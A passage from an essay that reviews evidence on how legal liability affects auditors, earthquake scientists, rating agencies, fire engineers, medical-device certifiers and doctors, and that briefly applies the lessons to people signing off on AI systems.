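The pressure returned in 2001 and 2002. Enron and WorldCom collapsed, a criminal case destroyed their auditor, Arthur Andersen, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Myers, Schmidt and Wilkins (2014), in *An investigation of recent changes in going concern reporting decisions*, found that large and small audit firms responded differently:

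| | Warnings to companies that survived (false alarms) | Failures without a warning (missed dangers) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest audit firms | Fewer | No increase |
| Smaller audit firms | More | Fewer |

The smaller firms warned more often, as the evaluator did when she began warning about mixed results. The largest firms became better at telling failing companies from the rest. They may have had the money and staff to investigate more thoroughly, while for a small firm the cheapest response was to issue more warnings. Or they may have dropped their financially weakest clients, who then moved to smaller firms. Myers and colleagues studied the combined effect of scandal, new regulation and legal risk, so the result cannot be credited to liability alone.

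Total numbers are less useful, because they depend on how many companies are struggling and so do not show whether auditors changed their threshold. Audit Analytics' *Going Concerns* reports a peak of 3,358 going-concern opinions in fiscal 2008, followed by eleven years of decline to about 1,782 in fiscal 2019.

None of this evidence concerns named individuals, because investors mostly sue the audit firm. But since 31 January 2017, US audit firms have had to disclose the name of the partner in charge of each audit. The largest firms had objected that this would make partners targets for lawsuits, and others had warned that it would make them overly cautious.

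Abbott, Boland and colleagues tested that prediction in *What's in a Name?*, using 1,984 annual reports from companies in financial distress. If naming partners made them defensive, they should have issued more warnings. Partners at the four largest firms issued fewer, and auditors also missed fewer of the companies that then went bankrupt. Abbott and colleagues suggest that partners wanted to be known for accuracy, a reputation they can earn quickly when their verdicts prove right or wrong within a year. They cite an experiment in which auditors invested less in a reputation for quality when the reward came later.

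This is encouraging for anyone who wants named signers, but it comes from a working paper that compares the year before the rule with the year after. Other studies of the same rule, using different measures of audit quality, disagree about whether it helped. The regulator also designed the rule to add as little legal risk as possible by keeping partners' names out of the documents that investors most often sue over, so it is mainly a test of publicity, with little added liability.

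### The L'Aquila trial

The Italian earthquake experts faced consequences far more serious than publicity. Small tremors had unsettled the city of L'Aquila for months when a stronger one, of magnitude 4.1, damaged some buildings on 30 March 2009. The next day Italy's Major Risks Commission, which advises the government on natural hazards, met there. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

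Before the earthquake, the authorities worried about too much public alarm. They reported Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who was forecasting an earthquake from radon readings, to the police for spreading panic. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, told a television interviewer that scientists considered the situation good because the tremors were releasing energy. Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal* reports that he said this before the commission had met, and that earthquake experts later said the claim had no validity.

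On 22 October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter, sentenced each of them to six years in prison and ordered them to pay more than €9 million in damages (Ide 2012, *Italy scientists sentenced to jail in quake trial*). The charges covered 29 of the deaths, Eos reports. According to The Conversation's *Scientists found guilty for L'Aquila earthquake deaths*, the court convicted them of giving "inaccurate, incomplete and contradictory information" about the danger. Many people wrongly thought it had punished scientists for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do.

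In November 2014 an appeal court cleared all six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's supreme court confirmed both decisions a year later, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015). Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey told Physics World after the appeal that the outcome seemed appropriate to her, since the court had acquitted the scientists who analysed the hazard and convicted the man who played it down in public. The scientists never went to prison, because Italian law left them free while they appealed, but they faced the case for about five years.

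The clearest example of a changed warning came three months after the first verdict. The Garfagnana, a district of Tuscany where a strong earthquake struck in 1920, had felt constant tremors for a week when one mayor decided, on 31 January 2013, to evacuate a town centre. The alarm spread to neighbouring towns, where thousands of people followed advice to sleep in their cars or in schools, and staff evacuated hospitals and care homes, but no earthquake came. BBC News' *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* (2013) quotes Franco Gabrielli, then head of Civil Protection, calling the alarm the "poisoned fruit" of the L'Aquila sentence. His spokesperson, Francesca Maffini, said that if the risk lay anywhere between zero and 40%, scientists would now say 40%, even if they thought it was closer to zero.

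If scientists really did that, a mayor could not tell a dangerous week from an ordinary one. But Maffini was giving her impression and offered no forecasts to support it. She and Gabrielli also worked for the department whose former deputy head the court had convicted, so they had reason to think badly of the verdict. A mayor, not a scientist, ordered the first evacuation. Stefano Gresta, president of Italy's national geophysics institute, agreed that the convictions had a big effect but thought communication between scientists and officials had also failed that night. One council's tweet telling people to sleep away from home had set off much of the alarm.

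More than 300 deaths would probably have made Italian mayors more cautious even if no prosecutor had brought a case. Phone apps were also alerting residents to every tremor, even those too small to feel. One evacuation is not enough to separate the trial's effect from these influences. That would require comparing official forecasts for similar tremors before and after 2012.

The evidence that experts became unwilling to advise is thinner. The day after the verdict, a government official and four experts from an agency that advises the Italian authorities in emergencies resigned in protest. Luciano Maiani, the physicist who headed the Major Risks Commission, said the ruling would make it impossible for professionals to give impartial advice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *5 Italian officials quit in protest over convictions tied to quake warning* (2012). But PreventionWeb's *Italian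 scientists suspend resignation over quake ruling* reports that the commission suspended its resignation within about a week, after the environment minister said he hoped an appeal court would overturn the verdict.

Other statements from the time were predictions. The president of the Italian Senate said that people would "think twice" before accepting such roles, DW reported, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science warned of a chilling effect on researchers. They may have been right, but neither could point to an expert who had turned down a post.

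Gresta described a smaller change in his own profession. He said scientists had become more aware that their role "must be exclusively limited to our results and interpretations". That could be an improvement if it stops officials from claiming that scientists gave reassurances they hadn't, as De Bernardinis had done. It also means that a mayor with a list of probabilities must decide alone whether to wake a town at night.

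## Refusing to sign: home safety forms, bond ratings and medical devices

The resignations after the L'Aquila verdict were widely reported, but certifiers who work for a fee can withdraw quietly by turning down jobs. Since 2010, American credit raters, British fire engineers and European device certifiers have each faced a sudden rise in liability or in uncertainty about it.

### Bond ratings, July 2010

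A US company that sells bonds to the public files a registration statement with the SEC. If the statement contains errors, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue the company and any expert, such as an accountant, who consented to being quoted in it. The expert has to prove that they investigated reasonably, and investors need not prove any intent to mislead.

SEC Rule 436(g) had exempted the main rating agencies from this liability since 1982 (Hamilton, 2011). The Dodd-Frank Act repealed the rule in 2010. The repeal was a greater threat to the agencies than the Act's better-known provision on reckless ratings, because ordinary carelessness is enough for liability under Section 11.

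President Obama signed the Act on 21 July 2010. The rating agencies could easily avoid liability, because a company could quote an expert's opinion only with the expert's consent. Fitch, Moody's, S&P and the smaller DBRS all refused. Fitch argued that ratings contain predictions that "by their nature cannot be verified as facts".

The refusal hardly affected ordinary corporate bonds, but it stopped new public sales of asset-backed securities, which are bonds backed by pools of mortgages, car loans or similar debts. SEC rules required the prospectus for such a bond to disclose its rating if the sale depended on one, and the agencies had just forbidden that. The first deal to stall was a $1.082 billion sale of bonds backed by car loans from Ford's finance arm, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2010).

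Ford wrote to the SEC on 22 July, and the SEC's staff replied the same day that for six months they would not act against issuers who left the ratings out. Ford then went ahead with its sale. In November the rating agencies were still refusing, and the staff extended the waiver "pending further notice". Their letter, *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (SEC, 2010), explains that without the waiver nobody could sell these bonds through a registered offering.

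By refusing, the agencies avoided the new liability and kept almost everything they would have gained from signing. They went on rating bonds and publishing the ratings, and declined only to let issuers quote the ratings in the one document that carried the liability.

A rough calculation shows why they wanted to. If an agency earned 0.05% of the Ford deal, its fee would be $541,000. Section 11 damages can reach the full price investors paid, so the fee would cover the risk of having to repay everything only if that risk were below one in 2,000. Bonds rarely lose their entire value, so damages would usually be smaller and the fee could cover a higher risk, but no agency could know how a court would judge a forecast.

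Others in the business thought the agencies were exaggerating the danger. In *Big three rating agencies prohibit use of their bond ratings* (Scott, 2010), Jerome Fons, who was helping to start a rival firm, Kroll Bond Ratings, called the refusal an over-reaction and said his firm would accept the change as a step towards accountability. Kroll had little business to lose and good reason to sound braver than its competitors. The SEC granted its waiver so quickly that nobody learned whether a newcomer would have consented and taken the work or the market would have stayed shut for months.

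The SEC's 2010 Ford Motor Credit letter was still in force in January 2022, although the Massachusetts attorney general had complained in 2011 that it defeated the intent of Congress. That month, Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022) asked the SEC to withdraw it. The ten organisations and individuals who signed included Frank Partnoy, who had proposed strict liability for gatekeepers two decades earlier. Congress had made raters liable for the ratings in a prospectus, and as a result the prospectuses for these bonds contained no ratings.

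### Home safety forms after Grenfell

In June 2017 a fire spread up the flammable cladding of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. Mortgage lenders became wary of flats in similar blocks, because a flat might be worth very little until somebody paid to replace the outer wall. At the end of 2019 the surveyors' professional body, RICS, and the lenders' trade associations introduced a form called EWS1 (External Wall System). A qualified person inspects the wall and signs one of two options. Option A means the building has little or no cladding. Option B means it has cladding, and the signer must decide whether the risk is low enough to leave it in place.

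No law required the form, but many owners could not sell without it because buyers could not get a mortgage.

Only a chartered or incorporated fire engineer, or someone with an equivalent qualification, could sign option B. Inside Housing reports an estimate that as many as nine in ten assessed buildings ended up in that category. The Institution of Fire Engineers counted 291 chartered engineers in July 2020 and 212 eight months later. Retirements and lapsed memberships may explain some of the fall. Meanwhile, new government advice had brought many more buildings into scope.

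RICS told Inside Housing that professional indemnity insurance, which pays claims over careless professional work, was "the main barrier" to having more assessors. In January 2021 it had begun training ordinary surveyors to assess lower blocks, but the firms it regulates must carry insurance, so trained surveyors still could not sign if insurers refused them cover, as happened in many cases.

The insurers' position is easy to understand. Suppose an engineer charges £10,000 to assess a wall that would cost £5 million to replace. Even ignoring the cost of her time, the fee covers the expected claim only if the chance of a successful claim is below one in 500. She may own far less than £5 million, so she might sign anyway, like the person with few assets in Shavell's example. Her insurer would have to pay much more of the claim. It cannot easily check how carefully she inspected the wall, and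 a new fire test on one common type of panel could lead to claims on hundreds of buildings at once.

The burden fell on the people who needed the form. Inside Housing reported that tens of thousands of leaseholders were waiting to sell, and that some had heard a check could take up to a decade. One seller told the consumer organisation Which? (2020) that his building's owner considered the block a low priority. He expected to lose about £150,000 if he had to sell to a cash buyer. According to the Fire Protection Association, a committee of MPs found that residents typically paid for the surveys through their service charges, even when the engineer found no defects. Scammers began to supply forged forms.

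The government first tried to reduce demand for the form. On 21 July 2021 it announced, on the advice of four fire and building experts, that lenders should not ask for the form in blocks under 18 metres, because these had no systemic risk of fire. UK government's *Major intervention from government and lenders to support leaseholders* (2021) says that one of the four, Dame Judith Hackitt, had seen "extreme risk aversion" in the market. HSBC, Barclays and Lloyds welcomed the advice, but lenders' own figures barely changed. The table combines *EWS1 (or equivalent) lender data on mortgage valuations for flats* (2022), from the housing ministry (DLUHC), with the UK government's later *EWS1 or equivalent Lender Data on Mortgage Valuations for flats* (2025).

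| Share of flat valuations needing a form | April–June 2021 | January–March 2022 | October–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flats | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Blocks of 1–4 storeys | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Blocks of 5–6 storeys | no comparable figure | 27% | 25% |
| Blocks of 7 storeys or more | 52% | 50% | 47% |

Most blocks of five or six storeys are below the 18-metre line, yet a quarter of valuations in these blocks still needed a form more than three years after the announcement. The figures overstate new requests because they include buildings that already had a form. The announcement did not change what a lender would lose if a wall turned out to be dangerous.

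The other remedy was state-backed insurance, which the government promised in February 2021 and launched in September 2022. According to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2022), the state had to accept unlimited liability, with expected losses of about £100 million that premiums would cover in full. Only accredited assessors could buy a policy, and auditors would check their completed forms.

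The scheme closed after 13 months, although RICS had said it would run for five years. Norris (2025), in *Update to Contingent Liability arising from the EWS1 Professional Indemnity Insurance Scheme*, explains that assessors could by then buy wider cover on the open market at a competitive price. The state had sold fewer policies than it expected, and its maximum loss is now £70 million. The policies last 15 years, so claims could arrive until 2038, and taxpayers will pay any costs that the premiums don't cover.

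It is unclear what brought private insurers back. The government credits its own measures, including PAS 9980, a standard method for appraising walls that gave assessors a published procedure to follow and to cite in court. Insurance for other professions also became easier to buy at about that time. Either way, assessors were still liable when the private market recovered, so liability alone cannot explain the shortage.

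A shortage of engineers may also affect who signs. The Institution of Fire Engineers expelled one engineer in March 2025, and RICS advised anyone worried about the forms involved to consult an independent professional. In early 2026 an MP was still asking ministers what help was available to people whose forms lenders would not accept. One disciplinary case does not show that the shortage lowered standards, but building owners who had waited years for any engineer could not easily choose a careful one.

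### Breast implants and the certifiers of medical devices

In the EU, a manufacturer of higher-risk medical devices needs a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private company that a national government has authorised to assess devices. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the breast implants of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). In late March 2010 it emerged that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. PIP went bankrupt, and distributors and women with the implants sued TÜV Rheinland.

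The courts disagreed for years about what the certificate had committed TÜV to:

- In 2013 a French court found TÜV liable and ordered it to pay millions of euros.
- In July 2015 an appeal court overturned that ruling, and hundreds of women had to return their compensation, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).
- In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice answered questions from a German court that was hearing a patient's claim. It ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. The German court then rejected the claim.
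- In May 2023 France's supreme court quashed all or part of several conflicting appeal judgments and sent the case to Lyon, as TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes.
- In 2024 the same court held that a certifier could be liable if it should have made unannounced inspections that might have exposed the defect, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

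TÜV argued throughout that its job was to check PIP's procedures, not the implants, and that PIP had systematically hidden the substitution. French courts treated TÜV as a victim of the fraud in the criminal case. Fourteen years after the fraud came to light, a certifier still could not be sure what its signature covered. The law firm CMS warned in *French PIP/TÜV decision* that certifiers might owe damages to distributors as well as patients, and that a manufacturer's fraud might be no defence if a thorough inspection would have found it.

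The scandal also shaped the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which requires notified bodies (device certifiers) to make surprise inspections, test samples and carry liability insurance. It also made them all reapply for authorisation. Europe had roughly 80 notified bodies in the early 2010s and a little under 60 by the end of the decade. Only 18 had authorisation under the new regulation in 2020, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the certifiers' association. The number rose to 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023.

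Most of the evidence suggests that something other than liability caused this apparent flight of certifiers. The 18 were the bodies that had already got through the new authorisation process, which has 15 steps, according to Citeline's *No Quick Fix When It Comes To EU Medtech Notified Body Designations*. After the scandal, governments also inspected certifiers more strictly, and some weak ones lost their authorisation, which was the purpose of the inspections. Brexit removed British certifiers from the EU list. The number of certifiers also kept growing after the French rulings of 2024, which should have frightened them away if liability were the cause. It rose from 45 at the end of 2023 to 53 in early 2026.

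Certification is slow. By the end of February 2026, manufacturers had lodged 31,902 applications under the regulation and certifiers had issued about 18,000 certificates, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). These totals do not give the exact backlog, because one application can lead to several certificates. About half of certifiers typically took 13 to 18 months to certify a manufacturer's quality system, according to a 2025 survey summarised in IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. When the product also had to be certified, 29% of certifiers took 19 to 24 months. However, the file was with the manufacturer for 58% of that time.

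Certifiers had refused only 989 applications, about 3%. The most common reasons were an incomplete application (39%) and a product outside the certifier's authorisation (26%), neither of which suggests fear of lawsuits. But these figures leave out companies turned away before they applied, such as a small company told that a certifier is taking no new clients.

A study by the consultancy EY for the European Commission found that more than half of device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the new rules, RAPS reports. The EU kept the certificate requirement, but in 2023 it gave makers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to meet it. In May 2026 the Commission set time limits for the certifiers' work.

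### Doctors who turn patients away

In medicine, researchers have measured refusals as well as shortages. Premiums had risen sharply for the Pennsylvania doctors whom Studdert and colleagues surveyed in 2003. According to HealthDay's *Doctors' Legal Woes Changing U.S. Health Care*, the price of a standard policy for a general surgeon at the largest insurer rose from $33,684 in 2000 to $72,518 three years later. Of the doctors surveyed, 42% said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up procedures that often go wrong or by avoiding patients who had complicated conditions or seemed likely to sue. The doubts about these doctors' reports of extra tests apply here too.

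Records of doctors' behavior show a narrower effect. David Dranove and Anne Gron studied an insurance crisis in Florida and found that neurosurgeons performed less brain surgery when premiums rose, while obstetricians did not change what they did.

The political argument has mostly been about the number of doctors. Before Texas limited malpractice damages in 2003, the Texas Medical Association printed waiting-room fliers saying that 152 counties had no obstetrician, and blamed lawsuits. After the reform, supporters said that doctors were flooding in. Hyman, Silver and colleagues (2012) tested both claims in *Does Tort Reform Affect Physician Supply?* Malpractice payouts fell from $24.39 to $5.27 per Texan between 2003 and 2009, and the largest insurer halved its prices, so more doctors should have come if liability had been keeping them away. But the study found no measurable change in the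 number of doctors treating patients per capita, whether overall, in high-risk specialties or in rural areas.

A group of Texas surgeons reached the opposite conclusion in *Tort Reform Is Associated with Significant Increases in Texas Physicians*. They counted doctors with a Texas licence, some of whom do not treat patients. Hyman and colleagues also found that licences grew faster than the population, so the two groups disagree largely about which count matters. The number of doctors seeing patients is clearly the better measure of access to care.

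Studies of other states find small effects or none. *Damage Caps and the Labor Supply of Physicians* (Paik, Black and Hyman, 2016) found that the nine states that adopted caps in the 2000s saw no increase in doctors overall, in rural areas or in high-risk specialties, except possibly plastic surgery. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a large increase. In Hyman and colleagues' review of work on earlier reforms, a study by David Matsa found 3% to 4% more doctors in the most thinly populated quarter of counties, but only six to ten years after a cap. Another study found 3.3% more doctors after three years but did not account for trends that began before the caps.

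Counting doctors doesn't show whether those who stay in Texas have stopped accepting frail patients. It makes sense that few leave, since a surgeon has trained for more than a decade and cannot easily earn as much doing anything else. But she can stop performing one dangerous type of operation and fill the time with safer ones.

### When refusing pays

The four groups differed most in what refusing cost them:

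| | What one signature could cost | Insurance | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating agencies | Up to the price of the whole bond issue | Played no visible part | Almost nothing, since they kept the rating work |
| Wall assessors | The bill for a block's cladding, over many years | Scarce until about 2023 | Low for engineers with other work |
| Device certifiers | Claims from every patient and distributor, on uncertain legal grounds | Compulsory | High, because certification is their business |
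| Doctors | Damages to one patient | Expensive but usually available | High for leaving medicine, low for dropping one operation |

The risk of large claims did not by itself make signers withdraw. Device certifiers may have faced the largest claims, yet the number of certifiers grew. They could charge manufacturers for the extra work, and refusing it would have left them with no business. The rating agencies had more money than the certifiers but refused at once, because they lost nothing by refusing.

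A small fee does the most damage when the person who would pay more is not the customer. Higher fees could have kept the wall assessors in the market, and a seller who stood to lose £150,000 would have paid several times the usual price. But the building's owner commissions the survey, and the owner had little to lose by waiting. Many assessors could not have taken the work without insurance anyway, even at a higher fee.

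A government could also take away the freedom to refuse. US law does this to hospital emergency departments, which must examine whoever arrives and stabilise anyone in an emergency, whatever the legal risk. Certifiers are harder to compel because they can avoid the risk by failing whatever they assess. An engineer who had to assess every block of flats could protect herself by finding that each one needed new cladding, and leaseholders would have to pay for the work instead of waiting for an assessment.

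## Cases where liability made work safer

Fear of liability can also lead a signer to prevent harm, as the law intends. Researchers test for this by checking whether injuries became more common after a state weakened liability, or whether work improved after someone had to sign it.

### Hospital injuries after damage caps

The best evidence that malpractice liability protects patients comes from states that capped damages. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared hospitals in five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with hospitals in 26 states that did not. It used patient records from 1999 to 2010 and 22 "patient safety indicators", which a US health agency designed to identify events that good care usually prevents, such as leaving an instrument inside a patient or infecting the blood through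 a catheter.

Needleman (2022), in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, reports that Zabinski and Black's combined measure of injuries rose by 16% after the caps. Malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31%. An earlier draft of Zabinski and Black's study put the rise in injuries at 10% to 15%. In the published version, they are slightly more cautious and describe an increase in "certain" non-fatal events.

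Deaths did not increase, which may be why earlier studies missed the effect, since many of them counted only deaths. "Hospitals make more mistakes, but they're not bad enough to kill you," Bernard Black told Relias Media, a healthcare publisher. The rise was also gradual, so a study of the first year or two after a cap would have missed most of it.

With only five states, the usual formulas for statistical error can be misleading. In a 2015 draft, Black and Zabinski used a different check, randomisation inference. The researcher pretends that other groups of states had adopted the caps and counts how often a rise as large as the real one appears by chance.

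Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed the draft for the law website Jotwell, still found the result surprising. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six valid claims brings no payment. Since insurers pay most of the rest, a cap should hardly change a careless doctor's behaviour. Black suggests that after a cap hospitals may also invest less in safety and doctors may attempt riskier procedures. Riskier procedures would cause more injuries even if everyone was as careful as before. But invasive heart procedures fell after the same caps, which counts against this explanation in cardiology.

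Injuries that often lead to lawsuits, such as instruments left in the body, became more common, but so did injuries that rarely do, such as catheter infections. Zabinski and Black think hospitals gradually relaxed their standards generally. But if fear of lawsuits had been preventing injuries, the ones patients often sue over should have increased most. A broad increase could also come from a change in how hospitals in the five states recorded complications in the billing data used to calculate the indicators.

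Needleman uses the 16% figure to argue that California should raise or remove its 1975 cap. He estimates that preventable events cost the state's public insurance programme about $1.5 billion in 2018, and that removing the cap would save $245 million of that. He assumes that ending a cap after nearly five decades would reduce harm by as much as adopting one increased it elsewhere. He also applies an average from 22 indicators to a different list of events, and one category that includes bedsores accounted for three-quarters of the cost of those events.

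### The other hospital studies

Most other studies have found much less. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies published since 1990. Some studies appear in more than one row:

| Outcome | Found no link with liability | Found some evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Births and birth injuries | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, outside obstetrics | 15 | 5 |
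| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient safety indicators | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

Their review probably understates any benefit of liability. In 21 of the 37 studies, researchers measured legal pressure by the number of claims, the cost of claims or the price of insurance. Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, point out that bad care may raise these measures even if legal pressure improves care. Suppose lawsuits make every surgeon in a city slightly more careful, but the careless ones still attract most of the claims. A researcher who compares surgeons will find more claims where patients do worse, and may conclude that lawsuits do not help. Studies of changes in the law mostly avoid this problem.

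Needleman objects that a statistically insignificant result doesn't show that the effect is zero. But he overstates the evidence when he says that the estimates in all but one of the studies of legal reform were consistent with worse care when liability fell. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) estimated the effect of damage caps on several measures of care, and the estimates fell on both sides of zero. The 2014 draft estimated that caps raised hospital deaths from selected conditions by 0.8% and lowered serious injuries to mothers by 2.2%. At the pessimistic end of the margins of error, a cap would have worsened these and three similar measures by 4% to 7%, well below 16%.

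The two studies covered different years and different injuries, so both could be right. Frakes and Jena's data ended in 2005, too early to show a gradual decline after the caps of the 2000s. They also counted only safety events during childbirth, while Zabinski and Black included surgery.

*Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (Frakes and Gruber, 2020) found no measurable worsening in childbirth outcomes even among military patients who could not sue at all.

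The newest review, by Courtemanche and Garuccio, also reports mostly null results on quality. But outside obstetrics, it lists two studies that found more harm to patients after caps. One is Zabinski and Black's, and the other found more deaths from medical and surgical complications. The review's overall finding that caps do not harm patients therefore fits most studies, but not all the good ones.

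### Making people pay for their own mistakes

Data on births provide better evidence of deterrence and help explain why most reforms had so little effect. In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2006) studied US birth certificates from 1989 to 2001 in states that changed their law. They compared damage caps with a reform of "joint and several liability", the rule that lets an injured person collect all the damages from any one of the people responsible.

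Suppose a jury decides that a hospital was 70% to blame for injuring a baby and the obstetrician 30%. Under the old rule, the parents could collect the full amount from either. The defendant who paid could then try to recover the others' shares, but might fail. Under the reform, only a defendant who was at least 50% to blame could owe the full amount. The obstetrician was less likely to pay for the hospital's mistakes, and the hospital less likely to pay for hers. Currie and MacLeod reasoned that this would make both more careful, while a cap would make them less careful. Their results fit the prediction:

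| | After a cap on non-economic damages | After reform of joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable complications | up 6% | down 13% |
| Caesarean sections | up about 5% | down about 7% |
| Complications doctors can rarely prevent, such as breech birth | no effect | no effect |
| Babies in poor condition at birth | no effect | no effect |

The unpreventable complications in the third row are a useful check, because they would probably have changed too if better record-keeping or healthier mothers had caused the fall in preventable ones. Doctors also performed fewer caesareans after the joint-liability reform, which is evidence against the idea that more accountable doctors always do more procedures.

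Another check relies on the fact that when an American court strikes down a reform as unconstitutional, the old rules apply even to injuries that happened while the reform was in force. Doctors who expect the decision therefore have a reason to change their behaviour early. Currie and MacLeod found that preventable complications rose in the year before courts struck down joint-liability reforms. It is hard to see what else would explain that timing, but this explanation requires doctors, or the hospitals that employ them, to follow constitutional cases closely. Sage and Underhill note that most doctors do not fully understand the law in their state.

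The joint-liability result remained when Currie and MacLeod left out each large state in turn. The effect of damage caps on complications was weaker, and became uncertain when they left out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas. Later work mostly supports the joint-liability result. In the birth studies that Courtemanche and Garuccio review, six findings show better outcomes after this reform, three show no change and none shows worse.

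Care improved even though the reform reduces the total that some defendants can owe. When several people sign off on one AI system, how closely each person's liability matches their own work may matter more than its size.

### Changing what the law expects

Frakes and Jena also studied a change in the legal standard of care. American courts once compared a doctor with others in the same area, so a doctor in a state with poor care could meet the standard by giving equally poor care. About 14 states replaced this "locality rule" with a national standard during the study period.

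Care improved markedly in states where it had been worse than average. With full controls, there were 9% fewer hospital deaths from the selected conditions, 22% fewer admissions that good outpatient care would have prevented, 29% fewer serious injuries to mothers and 42% fewer preventable complications of delivery. In states where care had been better than average, the new rule effectively allowed doctors to do less, but on most measures they did not.

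Effects this large deserve some suspicion. Few doctors would have read the new rule, and states with bad results often catch up with the rest anyway. But Frakes and Jena found no sign that these states were catching up before the law changed, which makes the law a more likely cause.

Frakes and Jena suspect that the national standard worked more by informing doctors than by frightening them, since it gave them a reason to find out what doctors elsewhere do. This would explain why care did not decline in the better states, where doctors already knew good practices and had little reason to drop them when the law allowed it. But they could not separate the effect of information from that of fear. If information accounted for most of the improvement, publishing the standard without any liability might have helped nearly as much.

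### How anaesthetists used their lawsuits

In the early 1980s anaesthetists were a small share of insured doctors in the United States but accounted for a much larger share of malpractice payouts. A healthy patient could come in for a minor operation and leave with brain damage because nobody noticed in time that she had stopped getting oxygen.

Any one hospital had too few anaesthetic accidents to learn much from them, but insurers had files on hundreds. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began its Closed Claims Project, in which anaesthetists read insurers' files on finished cases. The files contained medical records, testimony and expert opinions that doctors elsewhere would not normally see. Robert Caplan and colleagues reported in 1990 that about a third of the claims involved breathing problems. In 85% of those, the patient had died or suffered brain damage.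 Common causes were too little air reaching the lungs and a breathing tube placed in the gullet instead of the windpipe.

Two monitors could catch most of these mistakes within minutes. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and measures the oxygen in the blood. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath. It shows almost at once if the tube is in the stomach, because carbon dioxide does not keep coming back from there. The society adopted national monitoring standards in 1986 and later added both devices to them.

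Malpractice lawsuits usually make doctors more secretive. Engstrom notes that many experts think lawsuits lead doctors to hide mistakes, and Sage and Underhill say that blame and shame make doctors less open. In anaesthesia, however, lawsuits produced data on mistakes, and high premiums gave the profession and its insurers a reason to use it. Anaesthetists' premiums roughly halved in real terms over the next two decades.

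It is harder to say how much safer liability made anaesthesia. Harvard's hospitals adopted their own monitoring standards in 1985, before the Closed Claims Project had published anything, so the project's findings can explain only the later, stricter national rules. John Eichhorn, who helped write the Harvard standards, counted 11 major anaesthetic accidents among about a million fairly healthy patients between 1976 and 1988. Ten happened among roughly 757,000 patients before the standards and one among 244,000 afterwards. The accident rate fell about threefold, but the numbers are small enough that this could be chance. If nothing had changed, we would expect two or three accidents in the later group, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about one in five.

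The monitors themselves may have improved safety less than people usually think. Frederick Cheney and colleagues found that the share of claims involving death or brain damage fell steadily from 1975 to 2000, and the decline seemed unrelated to the spread of the monitors. In a Danish-led trial of 20,802 patients, anaesthetists with oximeters detected far more episodes of low oxygen, but their patients did not have clearly fewer complications. That trial was far too small to measure the effect on accidents that happen once in tens of thousands of operations, so it does not show that oximeters fail to prevent them.

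Anaesthesia was also changing for other reasons. Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer in Boston, had begun collecting anaesthetists' accounts of near misses in the 1970s, independently of the courts, and a 1982 television documentary about anaesthetic deaths embarrassed the profession. Drugs and training also improved. In Britain, where patients sued much less often, a confidential enquiry in 1987 attributed only about one death per 185,000 operations to anaesthesia alone. Countries count such deaths differently, but the enquiry shows that a profession can study its own accidents without lawsuits.

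Liability therefore most likely helped by making the problem expensive and leaving a written record of it. Fear of a personal court judgment probably mattered less, because insurers paid the damages.

### Auditors who sign their own names

Since April 2009, the partner in charge of a British company audit has had to sign the report in their own name as well as the firm's. Under the Companies Act 2006, being named does not expose the partner to any extra civil liability, but it is a crime to knowingly or recklessly include misleading statements in certain parts of an audit report.

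In a 2013 paper, Joseph Carcello and Chan Li studied what happened next. Companies made fewer unusual accounting adjustments of the kind managers use to move profits between years, and fewer companies narrowly met a profit target. Auditors issued more qualified reports, which warn readers about a problem in the accounts. Audit fees also rose, probably because partners were doing more work, charging for the added risk, or both.

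The new rule arrived during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be strict. Carcello and Li tried to adjust for this. Evidence from other countries is weaker. Allen Blay and colleagues found no clear improvement after the Netherlands introduced a similar rule in 2006. In the United States, firms name the partner on a form they file with the regulator, but the partner does not have to sign the report. In a 2019 study, Lauren Cunningham and colleagues compared the affected audits with several control groups and found no consistent change in quality or fees. Abbott and colleagues found better bankruptcy warnings after the same rule, but Cunningham's results make that finding harder to rely on.

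Signing a report personally may make auditors more careful than being named in a database does, but the British and American rules also differ in timing and in the auditors they affected, so nobody can attribute the difference in results to the signature alone.

### Named managers in British banks

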